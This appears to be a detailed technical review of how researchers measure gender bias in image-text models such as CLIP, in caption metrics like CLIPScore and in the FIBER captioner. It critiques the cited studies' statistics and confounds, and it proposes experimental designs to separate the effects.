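A model chooses a pronoun by comparing the scores in a row, which are all for the same picture. "Her" scores higher than "his" in both rows, so the model is right about the woman and wrong about the man. In a search, the model compares the scores in a column, which are all for the same sentence. The male doctor ranks first for "their". Raising every score in the "her" column by the same amount could change the pronoun choices but not the search rankings, while raising the scores in the man's row this way could change only the rankings.

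The example also fits another result from Hall and colleagues. When they allowed "their" as a third answer, CLIP chose it for 17% of the pictures, and more often for men than for women, with a difference of 12 points in pictures of one person. Neutral sentences seem to match men slightly better in CLIP, as if a person were a man unless something indicates otherwise. BLIP-2 chose "their" for only about 1% of the pictures, so it chose gendered pronouns far more consistently than CLIP in this sentence.

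### Does the person's gender change which objects CLIP recognises?

In the tests so far, the model has to give the gender of somebody doing a job or holding an object. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) instead gave CLIP the name of an object, such as "necktie", and measured how well its scores picked out the images that contain one, separately for images of men and of women. This is closer to testing which objects a captioner will mention.

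The study tested CLIP on 25,215 photographs with labels for 408 kinds of objects and people. CLIP recognized neckties better when the person was a man, and many other objects had gaps favoring either men or women. These gaps largely cancelled out when averaged over all objects. The researchers repeated the test on COCO and found 20 objects whose gaps exceeded 5 points in the same direction in both collections. Two other models built on CLIP, one that draws boxes around objects and one that labels every pixel, had similar gaps.

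The gaps also tended to match associations in word2vec, a text-only model trained on news articles. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues take this as a sign that language contributes to the bias.

Their measure, average precision, makes both findings difficult to interpret. Precision is the share of the images a model picks out that really contain the object, and it depends on how common the object is. Imagine 1,000 pictures of men, 100 of them with neckties, and 1,000 pictures of women, 10 of them with neckties. For both groups, the model finds 80% of the neckties and wrongly reports one in 1% of the other pictures:

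precision for men = 80 / (80 + 9) = 90%

precision for women = 8 / (8 + 9.9) = 45%

The model recognises neckties equally well in both groups, but its precision is twice as high for men. Average precision, which combines precision at many cut-off points, has the same problem, and the study describes no correction for it. Even if the model were unbiased, objects that usually appear with men would therefore tend to have higher scores for men, and they would also tend to have male associations in news text. Some of the gaps are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

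Some women were also wrongly labeled as wearing neckties when they were wearing halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck. A model that recognizes ordinary neckties will miss these, so the test will record worse performance on women.

### Tests of occupations from 2025

Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, used pictures that show no workplace. These came from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs of faces. For each of 33 healthcare jobs, they used two CLIP and two OpenCLIP models to find the 100 faces that best matched sentences such as "Photo of a dentist", then counted the men and women. The faces carry no information about anyone's job, so an unbiased model should return roughly the same mix of men and women as the collection.

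| Job | Men among the top 100 faces, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| Nurse | 1–10% |
| Hospital receptionist | 0–28% |
| Paramedic | 73–79% |
| Hospital guard | 77–92% |
| Ambulance driver | 88–95% |
| Dermatologist | 13–81% |

Here the link between nurses and women is very strong, unlike in PAO-EvalBias. The results for "surgeon" also differ. Men made up 68% of the search results on average, while on PAO-EvalBias CLIPScore was more accurate for female surgeons. These findings are compatible because a search is a different test from choosing a caption, and in PAO-EvalBias the person's clothes and surroundings may also affect the choice.

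A top-100 list makes small differences look large, because it uses only the best-scoring 0.1% of the faces. If the collection held equal numbers of men and women, the scores followed a bell curve, and men's scores were on average half a standard deviation higher, a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about 64% of the time. Yet men would fill about 85 of the top 100 places. The percentages are therefore a better measure of what a search engine user would see than of how strongly the model links a job to a gender.

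All four models agreed on nurses and ambulance drivers, but not on every job. For dermatologists, men made up 78% of the results with one version of CLIP and 24% with another, although both versions learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs. The two OpenCLIP models also disagreed, at 81% and 13%. The training data may determine how biased a model is on average, but it evidently doesn't determine which gender the model favors for every job.

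*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) examines how accurately CLIP identifies a person's occupation. CLIP recognised male and female legal secretaries about equally well, but was much more accurate for male lawyers than for female ones. The gap was generally wider in occupations with a larger share of men. VisoGender found no such pattern when CLIP had to name the person's gender, so CLIP's job stereotypes may be easier to detect when it has to name the job.

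In their test on face photographs, Konavoor and colleagues also report the usual associations, such as firefighters and carpenters with men and nurses with women. These were about twice as large as random labels would produce. Their results for broad types of work aren't usable, though. Domestic labour comes out closest to men and technical labour closest to women, which contradicts the paper's own examples, and most of the confidence intervals don't contain the corresponding estimates. The estimate for domestic labour is 1.18, far too large for a difference between two average CLIP cosines.

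### Does a biased matching model make a biased captioner?

Many captioning models use CLIP's image network, so they might inherit its associations. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this with 29 versions of CLIP. They measured each version's bias in matching images with text, then used that version to build models that write captions or answer questions about pictures, and measured the bias of those models. For captions, they used the gap in CIDEr scores between groups and the classifier test that Hirota and colleagues had introduced in 2022.

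The researchers found no consistent relationship between bias in a version of CLIP and bias in the captioner built on it. They ran 28 comparisons, covering different measures, tasks and attributes such as gender and skin tone. A version of CLIP that worked better for one group didn't necessarily lead to a captioner that worked better for that group.

Ramos and colleagues' explanation is that training the captioners partly removed the differences between the original models, including differences in bias. They connected each CLIP to a language model with fixed weights and trained the image side to work with it. After this training, the 29 image networks represented pictures much more similarly than before. The captioners could still be biased, and may all have picked up similar biases from the caption data or the language model.

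A ranking of matching models might also fail to predict captioner bias because it depends on the pictures used. Ramos and colleagues divided one image collection into groups of similar pictures and measured the models' gender bias on each group. The model with the fourth-lowest bias on the whole collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. The models' ranking on sports pictures had almost no correlation with their overall ranking (−0.01). If a bias score for CLIP doesn't predict the score on another set of pictures, it is unlikely to predict how a captioner behaves.

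The earlier study *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) supports this. It measures bias amplification in three families of models, once after general pre-training and again after training for a particular task, and finds that the two amounts are independent. FIBER went through the same two stages, so its captioning and matching models may differ in bias even though both started from the same network.

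### An experiment that would separate the two

FIBER's two modes make a better comparison possible. Researchers could give the captioner and the matching model the same pictures and the same pair of sentences. For the captioner, they would compare the probabilities of the complete sentences instead of letting it write freely:

captioner's lean = ln p("a woman who is a nurse" | image) − ln p("a man who is a nurse" | image)

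matching model's lean = score("a woman who is a nurse", image) − score("a man who is a nurse", image)

For each word, researchers would average the caption lean and the matching-score lean over equal numbers of men and women, then subtract the model's average over all words to remove any general preference for "man" or "woman". The two leans have different units, but their word rankings could still be compared. If "nurse" and "secretary" ranked near the top in both modes and "miner" near the bottom, captions and matching scores would show the same associations.

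Random variation would lower the correlation between the two modes even if their underlying associations were identical, so the researchers would also need to split the pictures in half and measure how well each mode's rankings correlate between the halves. If that correlation were 0.7 for both the captioner and the matching model, a correlation of 0.65 between the two modes, measured on halves of the same size, would mean that they agree almost completely.

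Running the matching model with its gates closed and then open would allow another comparison. If the associations changed, the mixing of image and text would be a likely cause. Finally, letting the captioner write freely would show how often it writes "person" rather than specifying a gender.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the gender associations in FIBER's matching scores and its captions. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports societal bias in both captioning and CLIP's matching, but that doesn't establish that both tasks link the same words to the same gender.

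## Can a biased score make a captioner more biased?

A biased score can probably make a captioner more biased, though the effect on FIBER was small. Developers who compare captioners by a biased score may choose the one that makes more gender errors, and a captioner trained to raise its score may learn the score's bias. Qiu and colleagues tested both possibilities with FIBER and CLIPScore. The clearest evidence that training passes on a bias comes from later work on models that generate video.

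### Choosing between two captioners

To get a less biased captioner for comparison, Qiu and colleagues edited FIBER's captions by rule. If FIBER had written "man" for a picture labelled "woman", and the caption contained no female word, they changed "man" to "woman". They did the reverse for pictures of men, and left out captions that the rule couldn't handle. Then they compared the CLIPScores of the original and corrected captions, here multiplied by 100:

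| Type of word | Average, original | Average, corrected | Original scored higher | Corrected scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 65.3 | 65.4 | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| Activities | 67.4 | 66.8 | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| Objects | 65.4 | 67.8 | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| All | 66.2 | 66.2 | 53.7% | 46.3% |

CLIPScore gave the corrected caption the higher score slightly less than half the time. A metric that reliably detected gender would do so almost every time.

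Objects showed the opposite result, and Qiu and colleagues don't explain why. The published averages are consistent with each other only if objects made up about a tenth of the comparisons, so objects had little influence on the total. A tenth is still probably a few hundred captions, so the 60.3% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 53.7% almost certainly refers only to FIBER's mistakes. About 94% of the captions had no gender error, so the correction left them unchanged and the two versions would have tied. But the shares in the table add up to 100% without any ties.

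The COCO results support the same conclusion. Correcting gender errors raised the average CIDEr score from 132.2 to 147.0, although only 1.4% of FIBER's captions had such an error. If the average covered every caption, each corrected one would have had to gain more than 1,000 points, about eight times the score of a typical caption. The average therefore probably covers only the 30 or so captions that FIBER got wrong. The CLIPScore was 76.3 for the originals and 76.2 for the corrected versions, a difference that is meaningless with so few captions.

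Testing only FIBER's mistakes also makes the task harder than usual. If a person is blurred or far away, CLIP may misjudge their gender for the same reason FIBER did. Some corrections may also have made a true caption false, for instance where FIBER had described a male hairdresser's female client. CLIPScore would then be right to score the original higher. The result is good evidence that CLIPScore would fail to detect FIBER's errors, but a metric that ignored gender would score 50%, so 53.7% looks more like chance than a strong bias toward wrong captions.

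### Why an average hides gender errors

Even a metric that detected every gender error would be a poor way to find the less biased captioner, because so few captions contain such errors. Correcting all of FIBER's gender errors on COCO would raise its CIDEr score over the whole test set by only about 0.2 points (1.4% of 14.8). The extra round of GOLD training raised it by 5.2, so a developer comparing average scores would see the effect of the training method but miss the gender errors.

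In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) found the same problem in newer models. They showed six chat models example pictures with captions before asking for a new caption. When given eight examples that all showed men, one model, Phi-3.5-vision, had an error rate 1.9 percentage points higher on women than on men. When all eight showed women, its error rate was 2.1 points higher on men.

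The quality scores barely changed. CLIPScore was 32.0 with the male examples and 31.7 with the female ones, and BLEU-4, an n-gram metric, was 35.8 and 36.4. Across all six models and two image collections, the choice of examples moved CLIPScore by at most 0.67 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that quality metrics can't replace a measure of gender bias. That seems right, but the result isn't evidence that CLIPScore itself is biased. The gender errors affected only a few captions in a hundred, and BLEU-4, which relies on human references, didn't reflect them either.

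The practical solution is to count gender errors separately from caption quality. *BioPro* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce gender bias in captions, uses METEOR and CLIPScore to check that the captions still describe the picture, and has a separate measure for the use of gendered words.

### Training FIBER to raise its score

Ordinary training makes human captions more probable. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own captions and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Qiu and colleagues used a form of it called minimum risk training. At each step they sampled five captions from FIBER, scored them, and used the scores to weight the captions when updating the model. In its usual form, the method tries to raise this sum:

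expected score = q₁ × score₁ + q₂ × score₂ + … + q₅ × score₅

Here q is the model's probability for a caption divided by the total probability of all five captions. To raise the sum, training has to shift probability towards captions that score above the current average.

This could go wrong with the picture of the male nurse. Suppose three of the five captions call him a man and score 0.67 each, two call him a woman and score 0.71 each, and all five are equally probable. The expected score is 0.686. The two wrong captions score above it, so training makes them more probable and the three correct captions less probable. One such picture would have little effect, but the same preference repeated over thousands of pictures could change which gender words the model tends to use.

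Qiu and colleagues took a FIBER model trained in the usual way and trained it further for one pass through PAO-EvalBias, with CLIPScore as the reward. The captions' average CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, and the gender error rate rose from 6.3% (confidence interval 6.07–6.52%) to 6.8% (6.58–7.03%). The intervals don't overlap, so the increase is probably not due to the choice of pictures. If the test covered about 46,000 captions, as the width of the intervals suggests, roughly 230 more of them had the wrong gender after the further training.

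The share of words with a significant gap between men and women rose from 58.6% before training to 61.3% afterwards, or from 106 to 111 of the 181 words on the list. Five words could easily have moved from just below the significance threshold to just above it.

It is less clear whether FIBER made more errors because it had learned CLIPScore's bias. CLIPScore favours "woman" for most of the words on which it is biased, so a captioner that learned this bias should mistake more men for women, and might make fewer mistakes on women. Qiu and colleagues report only the total error rate, so we can't tell whether this happened.

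Another, simpler explanation is that FIBER may have started to write "man" or "woman" where it used to write "person", if CLIPScore rewards specific captions. That would produce more correct gender words and more wrong ones, even if the reward favoured neither gender. The study doesn't report the rate of neutral captions before and after training, which would help to settle this. It also doesn't include a run on PAO-EvalBias with a different reward, which would show whether the extra training alone raises the error rate.

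On COCO, which has human references, Qiu and colleagues compared several rewards, each over three passes through the data. The last column is an estimate that assumes about 2,300 pictures have a gender label.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender errors | Wrong captions, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4% | 32 |
| CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6% | 37 |
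| CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2% | 28 |
| Both added together | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3% | 30 |

This order is what we would expect if CLIPScore did harm and CIDEr helped. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CIDEr rewards getting each word right, while CLIPScore rewards the overall similarity of text and picture. But the differences involve only a handful of captions.

The study's text describes the rise from 1.4% to 1.6% as significant, but its results table marks only the PAO-EvalBias increase as significant. The COCO intervals largely overlap (0.92–1.88% and 1.12–2.08%). This doesn't rule out a real difference, because both versions of FIBER captioned the same pictures. But even if training had added five errors and corrected none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The study also reports no repeated training runs, so it's unknown how much the error rate would vary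 between runs.

### Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore

As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose adding the two scores together:

combined score = CLIPScore + CIDEr

On a standard set of expert ratings, the rank correlation with human grades rose from 51.5 for CLIPScore alone to 53.8 for the sum. On PAO-EvalBias, the share of biased words fell from 54.9% to zero. The better agreement with people is a real advantage, but the zero follows from the way the test works, as the scores for the male nurse show:

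| Caption | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a man who is a nurse" | 0.67 | 7.00 | 7.67 |
| "a woman who is a nurse" | 0.71 | 3.00 | 3.71 |

Because the reference names the right gender, CIDEr is 4 points higher for the correct caption, while CLIPScore is 0.04 higher for the wrong one. CLIPScores rarely go above 1, so even if CLIPScore were far more biased, the correct caption would still have the higher total when the two scores are added.

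Similarly, correcting the gender words in the COCO captions raised the combined score from 208.5 to 223.2, and the whole increase came from CIDEr.

Human references don't always establish a person's gender. Suppose every reference is "a person riding a motorcycle", and two captions differ only in using "man" or "woman". Neither word matches the references, but CIDEr gives common words less weight, so an unmatched common word lowers the score less than an unmatched rare one. "Man" is more common than "woman" in COCO's captions, so CIDEr should score the "man" caption slightly higher. And if annotators guessed "man", as some did for the wheelie photograph, CIDEr would give a higher score to a caption that makes the same guess.

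A more informative test would combine CLIPScore with SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in two captions. SPICE runs from 0 to 1, so it wouldn't outweigh CLIPScore in the same way. The sum of CLIPScore and SPICE agreed most closely with the human ratings, at 55.1, but the study doesn't report the number of words on which it was biased. Adding BLEU-4 instead lowered the agreement slightly, to 51.3, so not every n-gram metric helps.

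Unlike CLIPScore alone, all these summed scores need human reference captions, so people must describe new photographs before the scores can be used to grade or train a captioner on them.

### Rewards for image and video generators

Haoyi Qiu and Nanyun Peng, who worked on the FIBER study, later worked on an experiment that did check the direction of the bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score how well an image fits a text and how much people are likely to prefer it. The researchers generated pictures of men and women doing the same 42 activities and scored them against sentences that referred to each subject only as a "person". Then they trained one video generator with each of three reward models and counted the men and women in its videos.

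| Reward model | Its preference for men over women, in standard deviations | Men in the videos after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

The generator moved in the direction of each reward's bias. This is better evidence than the small rise in FIBER's error rate that training passes on a bias. It also shows that a reward biased towards women can make a male-dominated generator more balanced. The size of the effect is harder to predict, since HPSv2.1 was slightly less biased towards women than PickScore but changed the videos more.

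In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gradually adjusted the random noise from which an image generator starts, to raise each image's score for prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". When they used CLIP as the reward, more than 26% of the pictures that initially showed women ended up classified as men. With ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, the figure was over 39%. The classifier was built on CLIP, so it may have missed some changes or exaggerated others.

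In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, CLIP slightly favored women (−0.07), so the two studies seem to differ on the direction of its bias. One used everyday activities and the other occupations, which may explain the difference. Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that reward models tended to score men's faces higher for mostly male jobs and women's faces higher for mostly female ones. The effect was weaker when the pictures showed uniforms and workplaces. Images given to a captioner usually include such details, so a reward might influence its gender words less than these face tests suggest.

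### Chat models as judges

Developers now also use chat models to grade captions. Nobody seems to have published a test of these models that, like PAO-EvalBias, pairs the same picture with a correct and an incorrect gender word, but related tests give reasons for caution.

Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, tested captions with added adjectives that the picture could neither confirm nor rule out. For the same pictures of objects such as a bed, adding "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%. A GPT-5-based judge scored the words in the same order, with smaller differences. The tests included gender words, but the main results concern cultural and economic ones. Agarwal and colleagues also simulated two captioners whose average CLIPScores differed by 0.7%, and found that changing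 the cultural wording reversed their order in about 16% of comparisons. A bias of that size could change which of two similar captioners a developer picks.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examines whether judges favour captions from particular models, including their own. One suspected reason is that judges overrate text they would have been likely to write. If so, a judge that is more likely to write "man" than "woman" for a person on a motorcycle might overrate captions that say "man", though the study examines preferences between models, not gender.

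A judge model can pass a test of equal treatment without being useful if it gives almost everything the same score. An older benchmark, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), had judge models rate how likely it was that the person in a picture did a given job, and edited the pictures to vary gender, race, age and other traits together. LLaVA-1.5 gave nearly equal scores to 84% of the pairs, against 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for CLIP. But when the task was to pick which of two images fitted a text better, LLaVA-1.5 tied more than half the pairs and was right on only 51% of the rest.

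In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), people and chat models rated how stereotyped generated images were on a scale from 0 to 5. One image showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People gave it 0.42 on average, while Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 both gave it 4, apparently because they associated the trophies with men and gave too little weight to the woman. Such a large disagreement was unusual. Over the 69 images that tested gender stereotypes, the two models' ratings had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the human ratings.

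## Do these tests measure gender, or what surrounds the person?

These tests measure both, and most can't separate the two. Photographs tend to show men and women in different places, with different objects and at different distances, so a model can treat pictures of men and women differently without responding to gender.

Suppose researchers ask a chat model whether the person in each picture could be a sports coach. It answers "yes" for 60% of the people on playing fields and 40% of the people indoors, whatever their gender. If 70% of the men but only 30% of the women are on playing fields, the results are:

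"yes" for men = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

"yes" for women = 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

The test shows a gap of 8 percentage points in favour of men, although the model would give the same answer for a man and a woman on the same field. The playing field is a spurious feature, meaning a part of the image, other than the person, that is correlated with gender.

### Traces of gender in COCO and OpenImages

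Meister, Zhao and colleagues looked for such features in COCO and OpenImages, another large photo collection, in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022). They trained a classifier to tell pictures of men from pictures of women, hid part of every picture, and checked whether it still worked. Their score is the chance that the classifier rates a random picture of a woman as more female than a random picture of a man, so guessing gives 50%.

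| What the classifier gets from each COCO picture | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The scene, with the person's outline blanked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4% |
| A white silhouette of the person | 74.8% |
| The scene, with a box over the person | 70.8% |
| Only the size and position of that box | 58.0% |
| The average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

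A picture's average colour, which is only three numbers, predicted gender better than guessing in both collections. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are close to the camera and have lighter skin. Women in COCO also fill more of the picture, on average 18% compared with 13% for men.

Removing the most gendered objects, such as skateboards, ties, handbags and hair driers, doesn't solve the problem. Even 10 object types picked at random from COCO's 80 gave a score of 58.0%, and 30 gave 66.8%. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) reports that COCO captions also help a classifier predict gender, even after explicit gender words are removed.

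Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove gender from such a collection without also removing the scenes and objects that models need to learn. They also doubt that "gender" is a good name for what a classifier predicts, since it may partly be predicting whether someone is the sort of person who tends to hold an umbrella.

However, a model doesn't necessarily use every trace available in the data. The first two rows of the table differ by less than a point, so the background added almost nothing when the person was visible to the classifier. Meister and colleagues make no causal claims, and they say the traces won't necessarily affect a given task or do harm. To find out whether models use the surroundings, researchers need to change the surroundings and test again.

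### Changing the surroundings

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, did this with four sets of real photographs that researchers often use to test for gender bias. They first checked how well each kind of spurious feature predicts gender on its own. The sets used for this check had equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

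| Image set | Photographs available | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 4,724 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 28,785 | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 5,960 | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 10,862 | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

PHASE has the strongest traces in every column. Its pictures come from Conceptual Captions, one of the collections FIBER learned from.

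The object figures probably overstate the role of the surroundings. An automatic detector listed the objects, and its list for one example picture includes "skirt" as well as "tennis racket". Annotators judge gender partly from clothes, which may be why a list of objects predicted gender better than the whole background did.

Next, Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs in four ways, each at three strengths. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects (but never the people), or blurred everything behind the person. To check that gender was still recognisable, they asked people to identify it in 200 of the most strongly altered pictures. The answers matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time.

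They then measured bias before and after. For chat models, they used 81 questions about personality, skills and jobs, such as "Is this person selfish?", and computed:

yes gap = share of "yes" for men − share of "yes" for women

For CLIP and similar matching models, they searched a set with equal numbers of men and women for neutral phrases such as "a photo of a doctor", and took the 1,000 best matches:

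skew = ln(share of the more common gender / 0.5)

A balanced result has a skew of 0, and a result with 60% men has a skew of 0.18. Finally, they computed how far each alteration moved the bias score:

relative change = 100 × | (original score − new score) / original score |

The weakest blur changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a chat model, by 166% on COCO-gender. The strongest blur changed its score by 203% on MIAP, the largest change for any chat model. The largest change for a matching model was 51%, for a small version of CLIP on PHASE. Blacking out 10% of the objects moved the scores of these two models by 20% and 17% on average. Changes in colour usually had less effect, and changes in brightness mostly moved the scores by less than 10%.

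Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests measure how models respond to spurious features instead of measuring their gender bias. Their results show that the surroundings affect the scores, but not that the tests fail to measure gender bias.

### Why the percentages look so large

A relative change can be large when the original score is small. LLaVA-OneVision's rate of "yes" outputs was 1.13 percentage points higher for women before the blur and 3.01 points higher after it, so the 166% change is a difference of less than two percentage points.

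The problem is clearer in Qwen2-VL, another chat model. With the weakest blur, its gap rose from 0.65 to 1.32 points on FACET (104%) and from 3.82 to 4.92 points on PHASE (29%), so PHASE had the larger rise in points but the smaller one in relative terms.

Hirota and colleagues knew about this problem and left out the 5 of 24 combinations of chat model and image set where the original gap was below half a percentage point. This removes the most extreme ratios, but a gap that grows from 0.6 to 1.2 points still counts as a 100% change.

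The alterations also changed which models looked least biased. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased chat model to the second most biased when objects were blacked out. But three of the models had started with nearly equal gaps of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 points, so their original order meant little. InternVL had a gap of 0.00 before and after, but the rule about small scores apparently excluded it from the ranking.

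The relative change also doesn't show whether the bias went up or down. In the matching models, blacking out objects nearly always lowered the skew. For the small version of CLIP on COCO-gender, it fell from 0.126 to 0.098 when 30% of the objects were blacked out. So the objects contributed to the measured bias, but most of it remained, and nobody knows how much would be left if all the objects were hidden.

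Blurring the background nearly always raised the skew. In the most extreme case, the average share of one gender rose from about 60% to about 65%. If the backgrounds had been creating the bias, blurring them should have reduced it. The blur may make the person stand out more, or the models may react to the blur itself.

Hirota and colleagues argue that changing a feature should barely move the score if the feature is unrelated to gender, and the small effect of lighting fits this. However, they assume that the altered pictures keep the same overall mix of colours, objects and backgrounds as the originals, and black patches and heavy blur change that mix. The brightness changes were also much milder than the patches and blur. Black patches of the same size in random places would have been a better control. Across all the alterations, how well a feature predicted gender correlated only loosely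 with how much altering it moved the score (0.31 for chat models and 0.54 for matching models).

### What search engines add to PAO-EvalBias

None of these experiments tested whether a captioner uses the right gender word, so their percentages can't be applied to FIBER. But the underlying objection does apply, because most of PAO-EvalBias came from web searches that named a gender. If search engines return different kinds of pictures for "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist", the test compares those differences as well as gender.

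The women in PAO-EvalBias are probably younger than the men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had people judge the ages of faces in Google Images. Women looked younger than men even when the search named the gender, as in "female doctor" and "male doctor". The difference averaged about 0.3 of an age band across 2,960 categories, with bands such as 25–34 and 35–54. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. If the women in the test images are younger, a model that recognises gender more easily at some ages would show a gap between men and women that has nothing to do with jobs.

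The pictures may also differ in how seriously they show the job. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) describe a "sexy construction worker problem", where many of the women in search results for construction workers were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly didn't do the job. Across 45 occupations, raters found people of the job's majority gender slightly more professional-looking and less inappropriate. Kay and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pictures of the minority gender really were worse or the raters were biased.

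This could explain some of CLIPScore's odd results, such as its higher accuracy on women for "soldier", "gun" and "tool". If many pictures of "a woman with a gun" are staged, with make-up and long hair, the women's gender may be easier to recognise than that of a man in a helmet. "Gun" would then count as woman-biased even if CLIP didn't link guns to women. Qiu and colleagues took some of the object pictures from COCO, where men also tend to be smaller in the frame, which may make them harder to recognise.

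### What survives the objection

If FIBER calls a female mechanic "a man", the caption is wrong whether the cause was her job, the wrench in her hand, the colour of the wall or bad light. So FIBER's 6.3% error rate is still valid, apart from mistakes in the labels and the word search. The accuracy gaps are also still valid for these pictures. But the objection undermines the explanation that FIBER makes these errors because it links the job to a gender.

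The explanation is especially weak for a captioner, because FIBER receives only a picture, and "mechanic" is the label the researchers gave that picture. An accuracy gap for "mechanic" is measured on one set of pictures, and other pictures of mechanics might give a different result.

CLIPScore does receive the word, so researchers could isolate its effect by scoring four captions for the same picture:

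effect of "nurse" = [score("a woman who is a nurse") − score("a man who is a nurse")] − [score("a woman") − score("a man")]

The colours, objects and background are identical in all four cases. If CLIP scored "a woman" higher than "a man" for the picture of the male nurse, the mistake could be explained without the word "nurse". Qiu and colleagues don't report this comparison, although it would require no new pictures.

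The model's task also matters. If a chat model rates people on sports fields as more "hardworking", its answer depends on the field, and calling that gender bias is misleading. But if a captioner writes "man" because the image contains a motorcycle, it is showing the bias that Hendricks and colleagues set out to reduce, and removing the motorcycle from the test would hide the problem. A captioner that calls a woman "a man" because she is tiny and out of focus has a different fault, which better image processing might fix.

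### Pairs of pictures that differ only in the person

The most direct way to answer the objection is to change the person and keep the scene the same. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with eight real photographs for each of six jobs. They used an AI image editor to change each face to show ten combinations of race and gender, while keeping the clothes, pose, lighting and background the same, which produced 480 pictures.

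The researchers showed five chat models, including GPT-5, two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more and which they would feel more comfortable approaching. The models tended to choose men for the first question and women for the second. The surroundings can't explain this, so at least some gender bias remains when the scene stays the same.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. A model that has to choose between two nearly identical pictures has little besides the face to base its choice on, so even a slight preference can decide almost every answer. Chen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders to guard against order effects. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer.

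Face-only edits would not work well for testing captions. Clothes and body shape also signal gender, so a picture with a man's face and a woman's blouse may have no clearly correct gender word. The edits also failed to show the intended race and gender about 2% of the time, which is more than FIBER's 1.4% error rate on COCO, so failed edits could account for many of the apparent errors.

Pictures generated from scratch, like those in PAIRS, give more control but may be less realistic. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative models for their alterations because such models have their own stereotypes and often change several things at once. A flaw shared by both pictures in a pair does little harm to the comparison, but the comparison suffers if the generator also gives women softer lighting or a different expression.

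Some evidence suggests that generated pictures can change a bias score. Xiang and colleagues replaced the real example photographs they showed to chat models with pictures generated from the same captions. Most of the models then mentioned gender less often in their own captions, and measured bias was lower when they did mention it. Caption quality hardly changed. The models saw these pictures as examples and did not have to describe them, but a test made of generated pictures might understate bias for similar reasons.

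### Reporting how stable a score is

Since no image set is likely to be free of spurious features, Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing the relative change next to the bias score. They also suggest combining the two:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × relative change)

α sets how much stability counts, and the relative change is a fraction, so 50% is 0.5. They say that a model with a yes gap of 0.05 and a relative change of 10% would be more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a change of 50%. Under their formula, this is true only if α is above 2. With α = 1, the combined scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the second model still looks better.

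The second model looks better with or without the formula. If its gap rose by 50%, it would reach 0.045, the same as the first model's gap after a 10% fall. Reporting the actual scores before and after each alteration would be more useful, because readers could see the size and direction of the change.

### When a model confuses two people

Bias scores can also reflect a general weakness of the model, such as confusing who is who in VisoGender's pictures of a man and a woman together. Darur and colleagues tried to correct for this.

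The first test compared a single word with different parts of the picture to check whether CLIP could find each person separately. "Man" and "woman" each matched the right person 94% of the time. Job titles matched the right person 77% of the time when a man was doing the job and 63% when a woman was. CLIP had much more trouble when a sentence combined the job with a pronoun.

The researchers then gave the models a hint, either in words ("the doctor on the left") or as a red circle around the professional. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap again means the model did better on women.

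| Model | No hint: accuracy | Gap | Hint in words: accuracy | Gap | Red circle: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38% | −37 | 48% | −20 | 58% | −33 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | 31% | −18 | 46% | −29 | 41% | −24 |
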